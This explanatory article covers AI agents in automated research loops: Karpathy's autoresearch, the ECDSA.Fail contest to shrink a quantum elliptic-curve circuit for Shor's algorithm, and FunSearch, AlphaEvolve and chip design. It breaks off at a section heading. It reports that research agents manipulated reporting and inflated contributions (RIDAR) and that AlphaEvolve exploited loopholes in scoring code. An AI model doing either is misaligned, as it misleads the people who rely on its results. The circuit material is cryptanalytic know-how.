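# How AI agents are changing the pace and verification of automated technical research

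## What an automated research loop is

In an automated research loop, software repeatedly changes a technical design, measures the new version, and keeps or discards it, with little human help between rounds. The design can be a circuit, a piece of code, an algorithm or a recipe for training a neural network. Programs that tune numerical settings this way have existed for years. Newer loops use a language model to propose the changes. It can read earlier results, write arbitrary code and try something that nobody listed in advance.

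An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools and memory, so that it can act, see what happened and choose its next step. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. An *evaluator* is the program that checks whether a candidate is valid and scores it. A *verifiable objective* is a goal that a program can score reliably with little time or computation, such as making code faster without breaking its tests. The *research loop* is the repeated cycle of proposing a change, building it, measuring it and keeping or discarding it. *Autoresearch* means handing many rounds of that loop to agents while people set the goal and the limits.

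Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later headed AI at Tesla, popularized the word "autoresearch" with a small project he published in March 2026. The idea is older. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), an account of a public contest to shrink a quantum circuit, places Karpathy's loop in the same line of work as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, earlier systems that search for programs by generating, scoring and revising them. Karpathy's version is small enough to show every part of such a loop.

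### One round of the loop

The project gives an agent a modest but real setup for training a language model on a single graphics processor (GPU). As Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, lays it out, three files matter. `prepare.py` prepares the data and contains the scoring code, and it stays fixed. `train.py` contains the model, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model's parameters) and the training procedure. The agent edits only this file, and everything in it is open to change. `program.md` holds instructions in plain English, and the human writes it. One round then goes like this:

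1. **Choose a base.** The agent starts from the best version of `train.py` so far.
2. **Propose a change.** This might be a different learning rate, a deeper network or a new way of computing attention.
3. **Build it.** The agent edits the code and launches it. Some candidates die here, because the program crashes or needs more memory than the GPU has.
4. **Measure it.** Training runs for exactly five minutes, after which the fixed code computes the score.
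5. **Keep or discard it.** If the score has improved, the edited file becomes the new base. If not, the agent goes back to the old one.
6. **Record the outcome.** The agent adds a line to a log with the version, the score, the memory used and a short description, for failures as well as successes.

The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. If the model assigns probability *p* to a text of *B* bytes, the score is −log₂(*p*)/*B*, and lower is better. Counting bytes rather than the model's own word fragments keeps the comparison fair when the vocabulary changes. The time limit also keeps it fair, because a larger model may learn more from each step but gets the same five minutes as a smaller one. However, as Karpathy acknowledges, the limit makes results from different hardware incomparable. The loop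 runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

In the best-known run, Karpathy had an agent spend two days improving the 12-layer version of nanochat, his low-budget project for training chatbots. He had already tuned it by hand. Kahn reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) that the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. When Karpathy applied those 20 together to a larger, 24-layer model, "time to GPT-2" fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%, according to Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026). The documentation of *nanochat* defines this measure as the time a machine with eight H100 GPUs needs to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a standard set of tests. The 11% therefore measures the speedup in training one small model, not in research as a whole.

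A careful engineer might have caught most of what the agent found. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a retelling of Karpathy's post, lists a missing multiplier that had left the model's attention too diffuse, a group of parameters with no regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting), and untidy optimiser settings. Karpathy did not present them as novel research. For comparison, the previous entry on the *nanochat* leaderboard, a switch to a different training dataset, had cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or 27%. An agent following the rules of the published autoresearch repository could not have made that switch, because the data-handling code is in the file it is not allowed to edit.

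The loop is not specific to machine learning. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran a variant on Liquid, the company's software for filling in web page templates. Willison (2026) reports that the resulting version processed templates 53% faster. The evaluator consisted of a test suite that checked whether a candidate was valid and a benchmark that scored it.

### Three degrees of automation

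"AI does the research" can describe very different arrangements, and the useful way to tell them apart is to ask what people still supply.

In *score optimisation*, people supply the goal and the evaluator, and the agent looks for a candidate that scores better. Karpathy's loop is an example. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a study of integrity violations by research agents, calls this metric-guided optimisation.

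In *task execution*, a person brings a question and a plan, and the agent carries out the plan, often with no single metric for judging the result. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, describes a process in which the researcher writes down the goals, constraints, failed approaches and promising directions, and the agent works for hours or days before delivering a report. The researcher must still verify the report, confirm that it is original, interpret it and decide whether it deserves publication.

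In *end-to-end research*, the agent also chooses the question or the method, interprets the results and writes them up. Research can therefore count as end-to-end even if a person chose the question. Siow and colleagues, for example, built 30 end-to-end tasks from published machine learning papers. They gave agents the research question but hid the method and conclusions, and the agents had to devise a method, run the experiments and write a paper. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a more independent system, which formulates subsidiary questions within a broad domain that humans define. The developers of a language model called ZGCM-1 reserve the top of their scale for still more independent AI, which identifies its own research objectives.

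A single project can combine different levels of automation. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the developers rated their own tasks and put experimentation and deployment at level 4 of 5, but the design of model architectures and learning algorithms at level 2, never above 3. These self-assessments concern autonomy rather than quality, but they illustrate why an average for the whole project would mislead. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a policy proposal, recommends that companies report automation levels for each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

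A parameter sweep is a borderline case at the simple end of the definition. It tries many values for settings that someone has listed in advance, and it needs an evaluator but no agent. Critics of Karpathy said he had merely rediscovered AutoML, the established practice of automating the design and tuning of models. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared agents with classical tuners on Karpathy's own task. They extracted 14 settings from `train.py` and gave each of nine methods 24 hours of GPU time in each of three runs. The starting score was about 0.991.

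| Method | Average best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Agent limited to the 14 settings, mid-sized model | 0.9904 |
| Random search over the 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent free to edit the code, mid-sized model | 0.9814 |
| Agent free to edit the code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| Best classical tuner (TPE) | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid of a classical tuner and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The agent did worse than random guessing on a plain sweep, but much better when it could edit code. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that editing code narrows the gap to classical methods without closing it. For Opus 4.6, however, the remaining difference of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the spread between repeated runs, so it seems fairer to call the result a tie. The models date from early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

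An agent can add new code to a training method, while a sweep only tries settings from a list. In a forum discussion of hopechong's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), Karpathy wrote that he had briefly considered the name "autotune", but he defended "autoresearch" by pointing to a second round of runs. He had told the agent to look for inspiration in a related project, modded-nanogpt. The agent did a good deal of tuning but also added new architecture code, some of which helped, and time to GPT-2 fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Another commenter objected that ordinary tuning would have found the vast majority of autoresearch's changes much faster, which the sweep results make plausible.

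The second round still counts as score optimisation. The agent could make far more changes than before, but Karpathy had chosen the goal, the evaluator and even where to look for ideas. The same rewrite would have been task execution if he had asked whether and why the new architecture helped, because the agent would then have had to choose fair comparisons, rule out other explanations and report what it found.

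An agent that picks its own question is clearly doing end-to-end research, but it has no ready-made evaluator if nobody has asked that question before. The agent could write one itself. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) had agents write 42 different scoring functions during a search for better solvers of a class of logic problems. But a human still set the overall goal, and choosing how to measure progress gives an agent less freedom than choosing what to work on. Zhang and colleagues also point out that if an agent optimises the objective as well, the problem of specifying it well remains, one level up.

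### Why some answers are cheaper to check than to find

A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only seconds to check. Wei uses such cases in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* to argue that AI will progress fastest where checking is easy. Cook (2024) gives a more extreme example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible because there are so many candidates, but checking a proposed pair takes a single multiplication, which a computer can do in a split second.

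Fast checking makes an unreliable generator useful. If each attempt takes time *g* to produce and *v* to check, and a fraction *s* of attempts pass, then each accepted candidate takes (*g* + *v*)/*s* on average. Karpathy's agent succeeded about once in 35 attempts, which would be a poor rate for a human researcher, but it still produced 20 successes in two days, or about one every two and a half hours. If each check had taken a week, one machine running one check at a time would have needed about eight months per improvement at the same success rate.

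Quick checks still use a lot of compute when agents run thousands of them. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set agents to work on a contest to train a small model in as few steps as possible by changing the optimiser, the schedules, the initialisation and some settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU hours, and the record fell from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

A test that is easy to run also may not be conclusive. Multiplying two numbers settles the factoring question, but a five-minute training run only approximates what a researcher cares about, which is how a larger model behaves after hours or weeks. Zhang and colleagues met the same problem with their logic solvers. A solver that looks fast on problems of up to 100 variables may scale poorly beyond 1,000, and testing at that size can require prohibitive resources. A measure that tracked the real goal well enough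 can also stop tracking it once someone optimises for it, a problem usually called *Goodhart's law*.

### Three questions about a result

We can ask three questions about a result from an automated research loop: whether it passes the check, whether its claim is true, and whether anyone understands why. The answers can differ, and much confusion about automated research comes from mistaking an answer to one question for an answer to another.

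A program decides whether a change passes the check, and a change can pass by luck. Anyone who compares 700 noisy measurements with the best so far will find some that look like improvements and are not. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha recounts that some of the gains from one of Karpathy's sessions did not replicate in the next. Karpathy commented, "These things are fragile." One of the gains that did not replicate came from a particular random seed, the arbitrary number that determines a run's random starting values. A worthless result that passes the check is a *false acceptance*. The remedy is an *independent retest*, meaning a new measurement on data that was not used to produce or select the result. Karpathy's trial on the 24-layer model partly met this standard, since it used a larger model and a different score. But it tested all 20 changes at once, so a useless change could have passed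 because the others helped.

The check can err in the other direction too. A change that pays off only after long training will lose a five-minute race.

Whether the claim is true depends on how broad it is. "This edit lowers the score after five minutes on this GPU" needs much less support than "this edit makes language models train faster", but agents often make the broader claim. Siow and colleagues examined 300 agent runs and found 3,964 integrity violations, of which 58% were manipulated reporting or inflated contributions. Language models detected the violations, and about 87% of their findings held up in a comparison with human annotators, so the count is approximate. The pattern is still hard to dismiss, and it also appeared on tasks with a ready-made evaluator, where an agent could report the correct score but describe the result inaccurately.

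Understanding why a change works is a further step beyond finding that it works. The missing multiplier in *nanochat* mattered because attention was too diffuse without it, and knowing this helps predict which other models would benefit from the same fix. A set of optimiser values that happens to work offers no such guidance. *nanochat*'s contribution rules require contributors to declare any substantial part from a language model that they did not write or do not fully understand, even if the code runs well. Even a formal proof, in which a small trusted program checks every step, can establish that a theorem holds without helping readers understand why.

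## A quantum circuit improved in public by people and agents

From 30 May 2026, more than a hundred people and their agents competed in the ECDSA.Fail contest to shrink one quantum circuit. The agents ran research loops, and every accepted improvement was made public so that anyone could build on it. Long and colleagues call this *open autoresearch*, in which a community of people and agents pursues a measurable goal, an evaluator checks each submission, and accepted submissions go onto a public leaderboard with their source code. The leaderboard also names the contributor and the AI model they declared, which makes this the best-documented case of agents in circuit design. Many of the people who wrote up the contest also organised it or competed in it, although two Google researchers reviewed drafts of the main report.

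### What the circuit has to do

The circuit adds two points on secp256k1, the elliptic curve that secures Bitcoin and Ethereum. The curve consists of the pairs (*x*, *y*) that satisfy *y*² = *x*³ + 7, with all arithmetic done modulo a 256-bit prime *p*, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by *p*. Adding two points means combining them into a third by a fixed rule. A Bitcoin user's private key is a number *k*, and the public key is the point you get by adding *k* copies of a standard starting point. Computing the public key from *k* takes a few hundred additions, but recovering *k* from the public key takes about 2¹²⁸ operations with the best known classical methods, which is far too many to be practical.

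A large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to recover a private key from a public key in elliptic curve cryptography (ECC). Most of the computation consists of point additions, 28 of them in the usual estimate, so a more efficient addition makes the whole attack more efficient. No such computer exists yet. Ivezic (2026), in *Why the Quantum Attack on ECC Keeps Getting Cheaper*, puts the public record at about 96 logical qubits, set in January 2026, while the circuits in this contest mostly need more than a thousand.

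A *logical qubit* is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes it as consisting of hundreds of physical qubits. A *Toffoli gate* flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and it requires far more resources on an error-corrected machine than simpler gates do. The contest score, where lower is better, is *Q* × *T*. *Q* is the largest number of logical qubits in use at any moment, and *T* is the average number of Toffoli gates executed. Designers can often save qubits by recomputing a value instead of storing it, but this takes more gates, so the score improves only if *Q* falls by a larger factor than *T* rises. The score is a rough guide to the physical resources needed, since it ignores, for example, how many gates can run at the same time.

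The goal is verifiable in the sense of the previous section. The rules exclude the operations that make quantum circuits hard to simulate, so an ordinary computer can run each submission on 9,024 test inputs and check the results.

Most of the cost comes from one division. To add points *R* and *A*, the circuit needs the slope of the line through them:

λ = (*y*_R − *y*_A) / (*x*_R − *x*_A) modulo *p*

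An ordinary computer does this quickly. But the inputs to a quantum circuit can be in superposition, a combination of many values at once, so the circuit has to follow one fixed schedule long enough for nearly all of them instead of stopping early for easy values. Because quantum operations are reversible, the circuit also can't erase its intermediate results. It must return its scratch qubits to zero, often by running earlier steps backwards.

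### How a secret circuit led to an open contest

On 31 March 2026, Google announced two circuits for the complete attack. Babbush and Neven report that one uses 90 million Toffoli gates and fewer than 1,200 logical qubits, and the other uses 70 million gates and fewer than 1,450 qubits. Google withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers. Instead, it published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that circuits of these sizes exist without revealing their design.

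An open version of Google's secret design appeared 63 days after Google's announcement, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026). Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the more efficient method, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that his team had already published the key technique in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. André Schrottenloher, of the French research institute Inria, recognized that the technique also applied to elliptic curve circuits. Schrottenloher (2026) reports in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* that his circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

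Gidney had expected something like this. He argues that announcing a solution while withholding it draws attention to the problem, and he calls the contest a direct consequence of Google's paper. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

Eigen Labs, a blockchain company, launched the contest in the same week. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Eigen Labs founder Sreeram Kannan said two students on his team had used agents to replicate about 80% of Google's result over a weekend. It is unclear what the 80% measures. The contest's starting circuit scored 3.6 times as high as Google's better one, so the figure describes either a different circuit or something other than the score.

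### Scores and submissions

The main results were as follows.

| Circuit | Qubits (*Q*) | Toffoli gates (*T*) | *Q* × *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 30 May | 2,715 | 3,960,753 | 10.75 billion |
| Best score on 26 July | 1,151 | 1,299,453 | 1.496 billion |
| Later "ping-pong" circuit | 1,321 | 952,707 | 1.259 billion |
| Fewest qubits on 26 July | 825 | 489,161,900 | 403.6 billion |

The score fell by 86% in eight weeks. By 26 July the contest's server had logged 826 submissions. It accepted 412 and rejected 253, and the other 161 failed. Long and colleagues stopped collecting data that day because a circuit had just scored less than half of Google's figure.

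A separate track rewarded low qubit counts regardless of the number of gates. The record was 825 qubits and later fell to 813. The 825-qubit circuit executes about 376 times as many Toffoli gates as the best-scoring July circuit, and its *Q* × *T* is far worse than that of the contest's starting circuit. Such a design would make sense only if qubits were very scarce and time was plentiful.

Participants could get a fourfold gain, out of the sevenfold total, by implementing a design from Schrottenloher's paper, which appeared within days of the contest's start. His gate-optimised circuit, excluding table lookups, has 1,446 qubits and about 1.86 million gates, which reduces the product of the two from 10.75 billion to 2.70 billion. The contest then improved on that design by a factor of 1.8 by July, and of 2.1 with the ping-pong circuit. These factors are approximate because Schrottenloher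 counts gates somewhat differently, but they are a fairer measure of what the contest added than the factor of seven.

Participants first packed the original design more tightly and reached about 2,002 qubits. They then got to 1,168 by adopting the method Schrottenloher had used, but stalled there because the circuit held both coordinates of the known point *A* in memory when it was using the most qubits. A rebuilt version loaded those coordinates only when fewer qubits were in use. This saved just one qubit at first, but it allowed smaller refinements to bring the count down to 1,151.

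Most accepted changes were small. Long and colleagues classified 400 of them and found that 244, or 61%, mainly removed unnecessary work, for example by comparing only the bits of two numbers that could affect the result. Only two mainly replaced one algorithm with another. The rare structural changes, however, accounted for a disproportionate share of the gains.

### Division by record and replay

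A variant of Euclid's algorithm ended the first plateau. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. An extended version also tracks a pair of coefficients, which yield the inverse needed for division. A direct quantum implementation has to store the two numbers, the coefficients and a history of its decisions at the same time.

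*Record and replay* splits the job in two. The circuit first runs Euclid's algorithm on the two numbers alone and records each decision in a transcript. It then applies the same decisions to a second pair of numbers, and this produces the quotient. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, a companion paper on the circuits, illustrate it by inverting 5 modulo 13. Each round follows three rules:

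1. If the second number is odd and smaller than the first, swap them.
2. If the second number is now odd, or was odd before the swap, subtract the first from it.
3. Halve the second number.

The full calculation looks like this. In the replay column, halving an odd number means adding 13 first, so half of 3 is (3 + 13) / 2 = 8.

| Decision recorded | Recorded pair | Replayed pair, modulo 13 |
|---|---|---|
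| (start) | 13, 5 | 0, 1 |
| swap, subtract, halve | 5, 4 | 1, 6 |
| halve | 5, 2 | 1, 3 |
| halve | 5, 1 | 1, 8 |
| swap, subtract, halve | 1, 2 | 8, 3 |
| halve | 1, 1 | 8, 8 |
| subtract, halve | 1, 0 | 8, 0 |

The answer is 8, which is correct because 5 × 8 = 40 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. The method works because, in every row, the recorded pair equals 5 times the replayed pair, modulo 13. This is true at the start because 13 counts as 0, so the recorded pair is (0, 5) and the replayed pair is (0, 1). Swapping, subtracting and halving all preserve the ratio. When the recorded pair reaches (1, 0), 5 times the first replayed number must equal 1 modulo 13, so that number is the inverse of 5.

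If the replay starts from (0, *y*) instead, it ends with *y*/5, so the circuit divides without a separate multiplication. Running the replay backwards performs multiplication, which the point addition also needs. The method also uses less memory, because the recorded numbers shrink as the transcript grows and the transcript can move into the qubits they free up. Afterwards the circuit runs the recording backwards to restore its input and clear the transcript.

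The best July circuit also compressed the transcript. Its version of the method, called Jump-2, allows a second halving within one step. Each step involves three yes-or-no decisions (whether to halve again, subtract and swap), which would normally take three qubits to record. But a swap never occurs without a subtraction, and if the number is already odd after one halving, a subtraction must follow, so only five of the eight combinations can occur. Three steps together have 5³ = 125 possible combinations, which fit into seven qubits (2⁷ = 128) instead of nine. Over all 261 steps, this cut the transcript from 783 qubits to 609.

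The low-qubit circuits used a different method. In the ordinary extended Euclidean algorithm, the two main numbers shrink as the coefficients grow, so the numbers and coefficients can share a register with a movable boundary between them. Proos and Zalka described this principle in 2003, and Luo and colleagues published an explicit quantum construction in 2026. When participants adopted that construction, their circuit shrank from 947 qubits to 851, but the gate count rose from 62 million to 464 million.

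### The ping-pong method

Even with a compressed transcript, the circuit must determine which of two long numbers is larger in most rounds. It uses Toffoli gates to compare many bits, perhaps swap the numbers, and later undo the comparison to clean up.

After 26 July, a submission avoided these comparisons altogether. It keeps both numbers odd and updates them in strict alternation, first the second, then the first, and so on, hence the name *ping-pong*. To choose the update, it looks only at the last two bits of each number, which show the remainder after division by 4. If the remainders match, the new value is half the sum of the two numbers. If they differ, it is half the difference. For 5 modulo 13 the sequence runs:

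(13, 5) → (13, 9) → (11, 9) → (11, −1) → (5, −1) → (5, −3) → (1, −3) → (1, −1)

In the first step, 13 and 5 both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the second number becomes (5 + 13)/2 = 9. In the third step, 11 and 9 leave different remainders, so the second number becomes (9 − 11)/2 = −1. The rule always gives another odd number, because the chosen sum or difference is even but not divisible by 4. The transcript needs only one bit per round, to record whether the circuit added or subtracted. Replaying it from (0, 1) gives (8, −8) modulo 13, and the circuit corrects the sign to get 8 again.

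The ping-pong circuit uses more memory and fewer gates than the circuit it was developed from. It runs 704 rounds and stores a qubit for each, so its peak memory rose from 1,150 to 1,321 qubits. Its Toffoli count fell by 26%, from 1,284,776 to 952,707, and the score fell by 15%. In the companion paper, Long and colleagues count the gates in two later versions stage by stage. They attribute 58% of the gates saved to the simpler recording rounds and 37% to a replay that uses fewer gates.

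The 704 rounds are not enough for every input, so the circuit occasionally fails. Shor's algorithm tolerates a small error rate, and the Google and Schrottenloher circuits are approximate too. Long and colleagues also built a more reliable ping-pong circuit with 768 rounds and some repairs, but it uses more resources.

### Comparison with the Google and Schrottenloher circuits

The July circuit and Google's do somewhat different jobs, so their scores of 1.496 billion and 2.993 billion are not directly comparable.

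The contest circuit adds a classical point *A* that is known in advance. Google and Schrottenloher estimate the resources for a version of Shor's algorithm that processes 16 bits at a time and uses them to pick one of 65,536 precomputed points from a table. Those 16 bits are quantum data, so the chosen point is too. A circuit for this version has to load the point, use it and clear it without disturbing the superposition. It also can't use some shortcuts that rely on classical data, such as skipping an operation when a bit is known to be 0.

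Long and colleagues adapted the July circuit to this harder task. Their first version needed 11 more qubits and about 30% more gates. The companion paper then presented a way to clear the looked-up point with fewer resources. The table below gives the companion paper's figures for single additions with table lookup. The figures for the Google and Schrottenloher circuits include a standard allowance for the lookup.

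| Circuit with table lookup | Qubits | Toffoli gates (millions) | Product (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | at most 1,191 | at most 2.90 | at most 3.45 |
| Google, fewer gates | at most 1,441 | at most 2.30 | at most 3.31 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,208 | 2.59 | 3.13 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,462 | 2.06 | 3.01 |
| ECDSA.Fail, Jump-2 | 1,162 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
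| ECDSA.Fail, ping-pong | 1,338 | 1.13 | 1.51 |
| ECDSA.Fail, repaired ping-pong | 1,419 | 1.36 | 1.92 |

Long and colleagues decline to rank the circuits strictly even on this basis. Google published only upper limits, so its actual circuits may use fewer resources. Schrottenloher counts the gates in his construction, while the contest averages the gates that actually execute, which favours the contest's circuits. The teams also tested their circuits differently, so the error rates may not match.

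The gap is wide enough that some of these differences probably do not matter much. If we count every Toffoli gate in the repaired ping-pong circuit, whether or not it executes, the total is 1.52 million and the product is 2.16 billion, which is still 28% below Schrottenloher's better figure. The contest therefore probably produced a more efficient point addition than any published before it, though by a smaller margin than in the headline comparison. Long and colleagues have not yet assembled the 28 additions and the other parts of Shor's algorithm into a complete circuit.

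### A plateau and two jumps

During the summer, Ivezic predicted that the leaderboard would "descend, then flatten." He argued that the field had largely used up its big conceptual advances, and that contestants were getting the last few percent of improvement from known ideas. He also cited two limits. Storing a point takes about 512 qubits in the usual representation, because it has two 256-bit coordinates. The number of gates must also grow roughly with the cube of the key length, however people arrange them.

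For a while the forecast looked right. The median improvement over one month was only about 0.05%, according to the newsletter Quantum Zeitgeist's summary of an announcement by the company doubleAI. In that announcement, doubleAI reported a much larger improvement. The public record was 1.49 billion, and its AI system WarpSpeed had designed a circuit with 1,205 qubits and 993,181 Toffoli gates, for a score of 1.20 billion. The two researchers on the project said they lacked deep expertise in quantum computing and had relied on the AI. doubleAI withheld the circuit and released a zero-knowledge proof, much as Google had done. The circuit's score is about 5% lower than that of the public ping-pong circuit, but other participants cannot study the design or build on it.

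The ping-pong circuit was the second jump, and it showed where the forecast went wrong. A cubic law describes how the gate count grows with key length, but it does not give the constant factor needed to work out how many gates a 256-bit key requires. The law therefore could not show how close the contest was to its limit. Ivezic expected only small gains in that constant factor, but a new way of organising Euclid's algorithm then cut the score by 15% in one step. A month of tiny gains had been poor evidence that the ideas had run out, though the 512-qubit limit still stands and the score may yet stop improving for good.

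### What people and agents contributed

People supplied the central architecture. Tanuj Khattar and colleagues at Google introduced record and replay in 2025, and Schrottenloher adapted it to point addition. Long and colleagues found no case in the contest record of an agent connecting the two on its own. Submissions used the method only after Schrottenloher's paper appeared.

This is weaker evidence about the limits of agents than it may seem. The paper appeared only a few days after the contest began, when few people had joined and nobody had yet built good tools for searching the literature with agents. We do not know whether an agent would have found the connection by July. After the connection became public, agents quickly implemented, tested and refined the method.

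Other structural changes also drew on earlier work by people. The low-qubit designs and the rebuilt circuit that broke the 1,168-qubit plateau both derived from TrailMix, an open project by the security company Trail of Bits.

The ping-pong method is the best candidate for a structural idea that came from agents. Long and colleagues credit an "agent-mediated workflow" with combining two known techniques: record and replay, and an older way of choosing between addition and subtraction based on the lowest bits. They call anything that surfaced or developed in such a workflow "agent-identified" and stress that the label does not imply autonomous invention. It is therefore unclear how much of the idea came from the agent rather than the person.

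In routine work, participants typically chose the direction, supplied background knowledge and decided whether a better score reflected a real improvement, while agents wrote and tested the code. Some participants had one agent coordinate several others, each testing a single hypothesis. Others had agents watch the leaderboard, work out what had changed in each new circuit and pass on whatever seemed reusable. Agents also kept logs of failed ideas and the assumptions behind them, so later agents could retry an idea once the circuit had changed.

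People were especially useful when progress required a temporary setback. A loop that keeps only improvements will reject a redesign whose unfinished versions perform worse. Some participants told their agents to rebuild a whole component and accept worse scores or failed tests along the way. Openness also helped, because several plateaus ended when someone other than the previous leader, sometimes a newcomer, tried a different approach.

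We cannot tell from these results how much the agents added, because the contest had no control group assigned to work without them. Participants also chose their own models, budgets and starting circuits. Most private failures went unrecorded, and there is no complete log of the time people spent, so we cannot calculate a success rate per attempt or compare the productivity of different tools. In the companion paper, Long and colleagues write that the record "does not isolate an agent advantage."

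The effect of agents is even harder to judge because the contest brought agents and new people to the circuit at the same time. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney estimated that the publicity around Google's secret circuits could easily multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred. A hundred people without agents, sharing their code and starting from Schrottenloher's design, would presumably have found some of the same savings, but it's impossible to tell from the record how many.

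## Chip design, fast code and new algorithms

The quantum circuit contest fits a general claim Karpathy had made. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, he wrote that a swarm of agents can take on "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate." Chip designers, programmers and algorithm researchers have many such metrics, but some are only early estimates of the results people want. For example, a designer can score a circuit in minutes and learn much later that the chip is no faster.

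### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Language models were improving programs through repeated changes and scoring well before Karpathy's project. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such system, FunSearch, in *Nature* in December 2023. FunSearch keeps a population of programs, whereas Karpathy's loop keeps only the best version. People write the evaluator and a program with one function left open. In each round, FunSearch picks a few high-scoring versions of that function, puts them into a prompt in order of score, and asks a language model for a better one. It runs the result and adds it to the population if it works. The population is split into groups that develop separately. FunSearch regularly discards the programs in the worse half of the groups and restarts those groups with good programs from the others, which makes the search less likely to get stuck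 on variations of one early idea.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, no three on a line, in an *n*-dimensional grid with three positions along each axis and lines that wrap around at the edges. Mathematicians want to know how large one can be. FunSearch evolved a function that gives every point a priority, and a fixed routine then added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions this produced a cap set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496. A computer can verify the result conclusively by counting the points and testing every line.

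AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same method to whole files of code, and its evaluations can run for hours. *Agentic AI for Physical Design R&D* (Ghose, Kahng and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside an open-source counterpart, OpenEvolve, and traces the idea back to AlphaDev, which used reinforcement learning to find faster sorting routines. AlphaEvolve was tested on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

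One improvement was in matrix multiplication. The textbook method multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve reduced this to 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The saving is tiny, but it compounds for larger matrices because the scheme also works when each of the 16 entries is itself a matrix, so a program can apply it repeatedly. The work for *n*×*n* matrices then grows like *n* to the power log₄ 48 ≈ 2.793, compared with log₄ 49 ≈ 2.807 for Strassen. Theorists know methods with exponents below 2.372, but these are impractical. AlphaEvolve evolved a numerical search program, and that program found the 48-multiplication scheme.

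Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon improved the scheme so that it still uses 48 multiplications but needs no complex numbers. In November 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues reported on 67 problems they had given to AlphaEvolve. It matched the best known answers on most and improved on several, but it was also very good at finding loopholes in their scoring code.

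AlphaEvolve's chip result was more modest. It removed some unnecessary bits from the description of an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, and Google's engineers confirmed that the change was correct. However, Alexander Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in the AlphaEvolve paper that software used in the next design stage had independently found the same saving. The change therefore probably did not improve the final chip.

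### From hardware description to layout

A digital chip goes through several stages of design, and a score at any stage depends on guesses about the later ones.

| Stage | What it produces | What designers still have to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware description | Code for what the circuit does in each clock cycle | Size, power and clock speed |
| Synthesis | A network of logic gates | The length of the wires |
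| Placement | A position for every gate and every *macro* (a large ready-made block, such as a memory) | The routes of the wires, including detours |
| Routing | A complete layout | How manufactured chips will differ from the model |

A processor's speed is the work it does per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. Designers can measure the work per cycle fairly easily by simulating the hardware description. They can raise it by adding logic that predicts which instruction comes next, so that the processor waits less often. But the clock can run only as fast as the slowest signal allows. If the new logic lengthens that signal's path, the clock has to slow down, which may cancel the gain. Much of a signal's delay comes from the wires, so designers can't know for certain which path is slowest until the layout exists.

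Designs that pass a benchmark's tests can also fail a stricter check. *RealBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that write the hardware language Verilog, reports that 44.2% of the GPT-4-Turbo designs that had passed an earlier benchmark's tests failed formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of selected test cases. The model is old, so the percentage is weak evidence about current agents, but the tests would be just as loose for a newer model. MLSysBook, an open textbook on AI-assisted computer architecture, warns that a search loop optimizing a simplified score often exploits quirks of the simulator.

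### Agents that lay out chips

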